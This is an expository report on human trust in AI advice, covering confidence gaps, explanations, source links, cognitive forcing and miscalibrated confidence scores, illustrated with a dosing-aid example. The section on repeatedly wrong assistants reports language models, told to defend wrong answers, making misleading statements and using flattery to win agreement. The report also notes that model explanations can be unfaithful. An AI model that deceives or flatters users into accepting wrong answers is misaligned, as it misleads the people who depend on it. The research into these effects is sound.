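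The benefit of sources is a little puzzling because people clicked on them only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer in 37.0% of cases, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no sources. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have already been more careful or more doubtful. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. Fake or irrelevant sources might make a wrong answer more convincing.

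Some explanations contradicted themselves. Theta's explanation for its wrong answer about Brazil included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contained a contradiction (69.7%) than when it did not (83.3%).

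Contradictions appeared in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of those for right ones, so they were an informative cue in this study. Most people who saw one still accepted the answer. The researchers found the contradictions in the model's text and did not add them, so something else about those three questions may have made people more sceptical. The contradictions were also in short, simple passages. A patient would be less likely to notice one between two laboratory values in a long medical answer.

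### Longer answers and the confidence gap

A language model assigns a probability to the answer it selects, which researchers can use as a measure of its confidence, but its explanations often leave out this information about its reliability. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared the model's confidence with how likely people thought the answer was to be right after reading the model's explanation. The 301 participants saw either multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, or GPT-4o mini's short answers to trivia questions. The models were right about 50% to 63% of the time, because the researchers deliberately included questions on which the models had little confidence.

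One of the two gaps measured, the calibration gap, concerns how closely confidence matches accuracy. People's confidence matched the models' accuracy much less closely than the models' own confidence did, and on the multiple-choice questions people were mostly too confident.

The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the models' confidence and people's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, compared with only about 59% to 60% for people's confidence and 50% for guessing. The models' default explanations therefore failed to convey much of what their probabilities indicated.

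The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, much as a friendly tone can, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination score, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the version with only a statement of certainty.

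When an explanation's wording matched the model's confidence, both gaps were smaller than with the default explanations. The researchers simulated this match by selecting the cases in which a low-, medium- or high-confidence phrase happened to accompany an answer with that level of model confidence. Nobody used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

It also did not improve people's answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. In the cases where they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Participants could therefore know more about which answers were doubtful without being able to supply better ones.

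### Assistants that are repeatedly wrong

People who can't judge an explanation might still learn from experience that an assistant is unreliable. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. During the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

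The first two experiments used GPT-4.5 and ended with a question on which participants had little confidence. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, 95% switched to the assistant's answer if it had always been right before, and 61% switched if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

The third experiment was a harder test for the assistant. The last question was the one that each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to have a conversation or see a bare hint that named an answer without any reasons. The table shows how many switched:

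| Type of advice | Assistant previously always right | Assistant previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. With feedback, people relied much less on the assistant that had been wrong, but the other assistant's good record made them more likely to be misled by its first error. Two-thirds gave up a correct answer they had been confident about. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* were similarly misled by a receiver that had worked for years.

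Conversations persuaded more people than hints did, but on the main measure a good track record had about as large an effect for hints as for conversations. The researchers infer that people may have learned how often the assistant was right without developing a special bond with it. If so, argument and track record would have separate effects on reliance.

Participants' judgments of the assistants did not always match how often they followed them. In the first experiment, participants rated the assistant that was always wrong an average of 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed it 61% of the time. The researchers estimated that participants would switch by chance about 40% of the time. In the second experiment, which had no feedback, participants correctly reported that the assistant that was always right had made fewer errors, but this did not affect how often they followed it.

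People could sometimes recognize a wrong argument without feedback. Across the four experiments, right arguments had an advantage of about 17 points over wrong ones when people began with 90% confidence in their own answer, but only about 1 point when they began with 50%. People usually ask an assistant about things they are unsure of, and the experiments found that unsure people were less able to tell right arguments from wrong ones. High confidence wasn't a reliable sign of knowledge, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

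The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Participants agreed with GPT-5 by the end of 83% of conversations, and with humans by the end of 65%. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics far more often. However, the clearest predictor of success across the language-model conversations was flattery. An assistant that flattered the participant in its first message was more likely to change their mind, even after allowing for how the participant had opened the conversation. Appeals to authority were associated with less success. These are correlations, but they suggest that people's feelings can affect how much they rely on an assistant, even in a conversation about physics.

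The experiments may overstate how easily people follow a faulty assistant in ordinary use. The researchers told the models which answer to defend, and accidental errors might come with weaker arguments than deliberate ones. Participants also received no reward for accuracy and held all five conversations in one session, while people who use an assistant for months have more chances to discover its faults.

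### Older models and newer ones

Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced with more capable ones. Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, and Kim and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o. The exam experiment used DeepSeek R1 and V3, with summaries by GPT-4o mini. GPT-5 is the most recent model in any of the experiments. Current models would get many of the test questions right, so the error rates in these studies do not apply to them.

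Language models' persuasive wrong answers are changing, and may be changing faster than people's responses to them. Jones and colleagues found that GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. When defending a wrong answer, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 admitted that the answer was wrong in 4.6% of such conversations, while GPT-5 never did. This change is partly due to GPT-5 following instructions better, but it also removed one of the few signs that could have warned a user.

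## Explanations that show when to doubt the system

Language models don't reliably flag their own mistakes, so designers can try adding a display meant to raise trust in outputs that are likely to be right and lower it in the others. The dosing aid, for example, could print a confidence score beside each dose, list the facts that count against it, show the laboratory report, or ask the clinician to choose a dose before showing its own. Such a display can help only if what it shows tends to differ between right and wrong outputs, or if it gets the user to check something that does.

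### Confidence scores

A confidence score is a model's estimate of the probability that its output is right. If the scores are accurate, outputs marked 90% are right nine times in ten and outputs marked 60% only six times in ten. A user can then tell which outputs to question without knowing how the model works.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested confidence scores with 72 people. Participants predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. After each prediction, they chose between their own answer and an AI model's. Before choosing, some saw a score for how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

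When participants saw the model's confidence scores, they chose its answer more often if its confidence was above 80%, and apparently a little less often if it was below 60%. Without the scores, they used the model about equally at every level of confidence. The scores had the same effect when the researchers hid the model's answer and participants had to decide whether to use it.

But the scores did not make participants' final decisions detectably more accurate. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, and the model did better at every level of confidence. If the model is 55% sure about someone, and a participant would be right about such people half the time, the participant has good reason to doubt the model but no better judgment to use instead. When the model was very confident, participants usually agreed with it already, so the scores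 could change few decisions.

A low confidence score is more useful to someone who has another way to check the prediction. A clinician who sees a confidence score of only 55% from the dosing aid can order a new blood test, whereas participants in this experiment could only fall back on their own guess. But even the model's least confident predictions were right about half the time, so anyone who rejected them all would have discarded many correct answers.

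In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the score with a bar chart showing how much each fact contributed to the prediction. They thought an uncertain prediction might have no prominent bars, which would alert people to the uncertainty. But participants used the model about as much when it was uncertain as when it was confident. Only nine people saw the charts, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

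Later research has found that information about reliability can also help. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites several studies in which people got better at telling right advice from wrong after seeing how likely the advice was to be correct or how uncertain the system was about the case. Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged a language model's answers more accurately when the wording happened to match the model's confidence.

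### Explaining the doubt

A clinician can't tell from a confidence score of 55% what to check. The dosing aid could add an uncertainty explanation, which gives the reasons for the system's level of confidence, such as "Confidence is low because the eGFR of 28 comes from a day when the patient was dehydrated." This differs from a verdict explanation, which gives the reasons for the system's answer, such as "Half the usual dose, because the eGFR is below 30."

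*Show me the evidence* compared verdict explanations with uncertainty explanations in a fact-checking experiment with 208 people. A language model used two documents to judge a claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. One group of participants saw a verdict explanation. Another saw an uncertainty explanation, which picked out passages that agreed or conflicted with the claim and described how they had affected the model's certainty. A third group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could open the two documents on the same screen.

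For each of eight claims, participants chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research. The model was wrong about half the claims.

| What people saw | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty explanation | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |
| Verdict explanation | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |

The sensitivity values, calculated here from the pooled percentages, are almost identical. People who saw uncertainty explanations used slightly fewer verdicts of both kinds. This looks like a small acceptance shift, but the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. Neither kind of explanation measurably changed people's trust ratings or confidence in their decisions.

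Some of the uncertainty explanations were hard to follow. One was about a claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as people had spent building it. A document's headline denied that a professor had said this, and the explanation cited the headline as a reason to be more certain that the claim was false. It then cited part of the same headline as a reason to be less certain, because the words overlapped with the claim. One participant described some explanations as "very contradictory and confused".

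A clearer explanation of the model's uncertainty could still be unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, raises this risk for explanations in general. If the dosing aid attributed its low confidence to the patient's age when the real cause was conflicting blood results, a clinician would check the wrong thing.

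### Showing the evidence

The two kinds of explanation may have made so little difference because participants also had the documents. Participants said they had used them in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and only three people never opened one. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people clicked on sources only about a quarter of the time, but those sources were links to other websites, whereas these documents opened beside the verdict.

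In Fok and Weld's terms, the documents made some verdicts verifiable, because a reader could find that a document contradicted the verdict. *Show me the evidence* concludes that access to evidence let people evaluate the model successfully whichever explanation they saw. The results fit this conclusion but can't establish it, because the experiment had no comparison group without the documents. Its participants told right outputs from wrong ones better than participants in the exam experiment (a d′ of about 1.0, against 0.57 at best), but checking a claim against two documents is a very different task from checking a chemistry solution.

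Explanations also led people to read less of the evidence. Of the participants with no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% of those with an uncertainty explanation and 57% of those with a verdict explanation. Reading less may have saved them effort without harming their decisions, since all three groups judged the verdicts about equally well. Skipping documents would be riskier if the explanations often misreported them, because people would not find out.

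Reading takes time, and people who have the evidence may not need the system's opinion. In a pilot, the researchers asked people to judge the claims directly, with no time limit, and people often read the documents and ignored the model. The researchers then asked instead whether to use the model's verdict, and allowed five minutes per claim. Even with the documents, participants chose to do more research on about 27% of the correct verdicts, so some of that research would have been unnecessary.

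Evidence can also persuade people without helping them judge whether a claim is true. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was credible, though a false statistic could have had the same effect.

### Splitting the advice by source

A system that combines several kinds of data can also show its assessment from each kind. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. The model assessed each car from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone and from both together. All participants saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the two separate ones.

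The researchers expected the split to help most when the separate assessments conflicted, because seeing a conflict might lead people to look harder at the car. To isolate this effect, they chose cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Participants therefore couldn't use agreement to judge whether the advice was right.

| Separate assessments | Accepted right advice: hidden → shown | Overrode wrong advice: hidden → shown |
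|---|---|---|
| All cars | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |
| They agreed | 70.8% → 80.0% | 37.5% → 25.0% |
| They conflicted | 68.8% → 69.4% | 46.2% → 46.7% |

Showing people the split made them accept correct advice more often but override wrong advice less often. This change came entirely from cars on which the assessments agreed. When the assessments conflicted, people behaved almost exactly as they did without seeing the split.

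The same model assessed both the photographs and the specifications, so both assessments could rest on the same mistaken assumptions about prices. Their agreement may still have looked like independent confirmation. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers were similarly falsely reassured by an alarm that compared two positions from the same source.

Overall, the split raised the share of correct decisions by 2.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Any real gain would have come from participants accepting the model's advice more often, since the model was more accurate than they were. About two-thirds of the advice they overrode was correct.

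Some participants also saw written explanations, which did not detectably improve discrimination. These gave reasons for each assessment but did not explain why the assessments based on the photographs and the specifications differed. The paper suggests explaining the conflict and what it implies about the advice, and showing the separate assessments only when they conflict. Whether this would help depends on the system. In this experiment, a warning about conflicts would not have helped, because the advice was right just as often when the assessments conflicted as when they agreed.

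People in the experiment also never learned whether their decisions were correct. With feedback, they might have discovered that agreement did not predict whether the system was right. In a system where conflict did predict errors, they might have learned to treat it as a warning.

### Telling people about limits in advance

Designers can also tell users in advance where a system tends to fail. This could help users adjust their trust as conditions change. For example, a driver who knows that glare can interfere with a car's sensors has a reason to pay more attention on a bright day.

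In a driving-simulator experiment with 47 people, some drivers learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could make the automation malfunction. They also went through a practice malfunction, in which the car warned them and pulled over. Other drivers learned only that the car had a safe mode. During the main drive, about half of each group experienced a malfunction.

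Among drivers without the advance notice, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 on a seven-point scale after the malfunction, then recovered to 5.55. Among drivers who received the notice, average trust changed little, from 5.75 to 5.67 and then to 5.83. The notice did not detectably reduce trust at the start of the drive, so telling drivers about the limits had no obvious downside beyond the time needed for instruction and practice.

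Steady trust is reasonable if drivers already expected occasional failures, since they would learn little from one more, but it could also mean that the notice had made them complacent. The experiment measured trust with questionnaires and did not test whether drivers watched the car more closely near white trucks, which would have been better evidence of calibration. The groups that experienced a malfunction had only 11 and 12 people. Because the notice came with practice, the effect of the explanation alone is unknown.

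### Making people think before they accept

People can ignore even a good warning. An interface that uses cognitive forcing makes them think about the problem before they can accept an answer. The dosing aid might require the clinician to enter her own dose estimate first, impose a short delay, or show its calculations without the final figure. These steps don't show whether the aid is right, but any of them might lead her to remember this morning's blood result.

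*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found in an experiment that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on an AI system compared with simply explaining its recommendations. However, people tended to trust and like a design less when they performed better with it. Cognitive forcing also helped people more if they had a high need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. In a hospital, it might therefore be least effective for staff who are not inclined to check the system's recommendations.

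Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured the effects on right and wrong advice separately. They gave about 400 people two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. People answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. They saw the advice in one of four forms:

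- the ordinary answer with an explanation
- the same text with a fixed disclaimer, reminding people to verify the information
- the same text with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink
- an implicit answer, which argued for an option without naming it or left out the last step of a calculation

The table gives the results for the logic questions, where half the advice was wrong. It counts only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the advice. The last column was calculated for this report from the other two.

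| Form of advice | Switched to right advice | Kept own answer against wrong advice | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 66% | 44% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.70 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 0.36 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 0.53 |

Highlighting and implicit answers made people resist wrong advice more often. They also appeared to make people reject more of the right advice, though this effect was not statistically significant. If that effect is real, then in cases where the person and the system disagree, implicit answers would increase the number of sound decisions about whether to rely on the advice only if the advice were right less than about 70% of the time. For highlighting, the limit would be about 56%.

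The disclaimer did best, with people following right advice more often and wrong advice less often. It was the same for right and wrong advice, so people could not use it to decide which advice to doubt. If it worked, it probably did so by prompting them to reread the question. The evidence that it worked is thin. Bo and colleagues measured improvement by dividing the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. Of the 12 comparisons they report on this measure, across both tasks, only the disclaimer's effect on logic questions was significant (p = 0.04), and one such result in 12 could easily be chance. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a disclaimer that never changes.

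Their ratio can also improve misleadingly when people merely become more cautious. If someone goes from accepting 75% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice to accepting 50% and 25%, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2, although sensitivity stays at 0.67. Greater caution doesn't explain the disclaimer's result, since people with the disclaimer accepted slightly more of the right advice.

In the jar task, people given the implicit answer had to finish the calculation themselves, and many evidently didn't. The share who moved towards the advice at all when it was better than their own estimate fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who stuck to their estimate when the advice was no better rose from 15% to 43%. Relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate, people given the implicit answer spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those given the ordinary answer. Highlighting also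 took extra time, and it lowered people's ratings of the advice's accuracy and helpfulness. The disclaimer took little extra time.

None of the three changes measurably improved the accuracy of people's final answers in either task. On the logic questions, people also became more confident after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice than after a right one. The disclaimer was a partial exception, because people who followed the advice gained less confidence when the advice was wrong.

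These effects may be smaller than they would be in ordinary use, because answering before seeing the advice is itself a form of cognitive forcing. Even the group given ordinary advice had already thought about each question. A clinician who sees a recommendation as soon as she opens a patient's record has not yet thought about the case, so a disclaimer or an implicit answer could change her behaviour more.

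### When the confidence signal is wrong

Zhang and colleagues checked that their model's confidence matched its accuracy before showing it to anyone, and they note that AI models' confidence scores are often less accurate. They also trained and tested the model on people from the same census data. A confidence score that is accurate in the hospital where developers tested a system may be too high in another hospital with different patients.

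The consequences depend on how the score is wrong. Suppose an aid's recommendations are correct for 80 of 100 patients, and a clinician accepts any recommendation with a score of at least 80% and rechecks the others. An accurate score is 90% for 70 of the patients, and the aid is correct for 63 of them. It is 57% for the other 30, and the aid is correct for 17 of them. An inflated score separates the patients into the same two groups but reads 97% and 82%. A score unrelated to accuracy also reads 90% for 70 patients and 57% for 30, but the aid is correct equally often in both groups.

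| Score | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right recommendations rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 63 | 7 | 17 |
| Inflated | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Unrelated to correctness | 56 | 14 | 24 |

The inflated score leads the clinician to accept all 20 wrong recommendations. However, if she later learns which ones were wrong, she can raise her threshold to 90% and do as well as with the accurate score. Developers can also compare past scores with outcomes and adjust the displayed scores accordingly. Neither changing the threshold nor adjusting the display would fix the unrelated score, because wrong recommendations are as likely as right ones to score high. With that score, she rechecks 24 right recommendations and still accepts 14 wrong ones.

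The fact-checking experiment suggests that people act on a certainty score even when it is unrelated to accuracy. The researchers chose the eight claims so that the model was wrong about half of them, whether its certainty was high or low. Participants used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. This gap was about 21 points for people who saw no explanation and 12 points for those who saw an uncertainty explanation. Explaining the score may have made people rely on it less, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Participants saw only eight claims and got no feedback, so they had little chance to learn that the score was useless.

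The score was also easy to misread. The model judged the windmill claim false with 31% certainty. The researchers had calculated certainty from how evenly the model divided its probability between "true" and "false", but a reader couldn't tell this from the number alone and might mistake it for the probability that the verdict was right. On that reading, the claim would be more likely true than false.

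A signal can also measure uncertainty about something other than correctness. Bo and colleagues tested highlighting that marked words the model had given a low probability, with red for those below about 37% and pink for those below about 61%. A language model may divide its probability between "reduces" and "lowers", which mean the same thing, so the highlighting can direct readers to a harmless choice of vocabulary. The model may also give a high probability to every word of a false sentence, which then remains unmarked. Participants learned what the colours were supposed to mean but not how the researchers had chosen which words to mark.

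The dosing aid could have a similar fault. It might report 99% confidence because it almost always applies its rule correctly, but that score does not measure whether half a dose is right for this patient today. Unless the aid accounts for the age of the blood sample, its score will be just as high for last week's result as for this morning's. Printing the sample's date beside the 28 would give the clinician a reason to look for a newer result.
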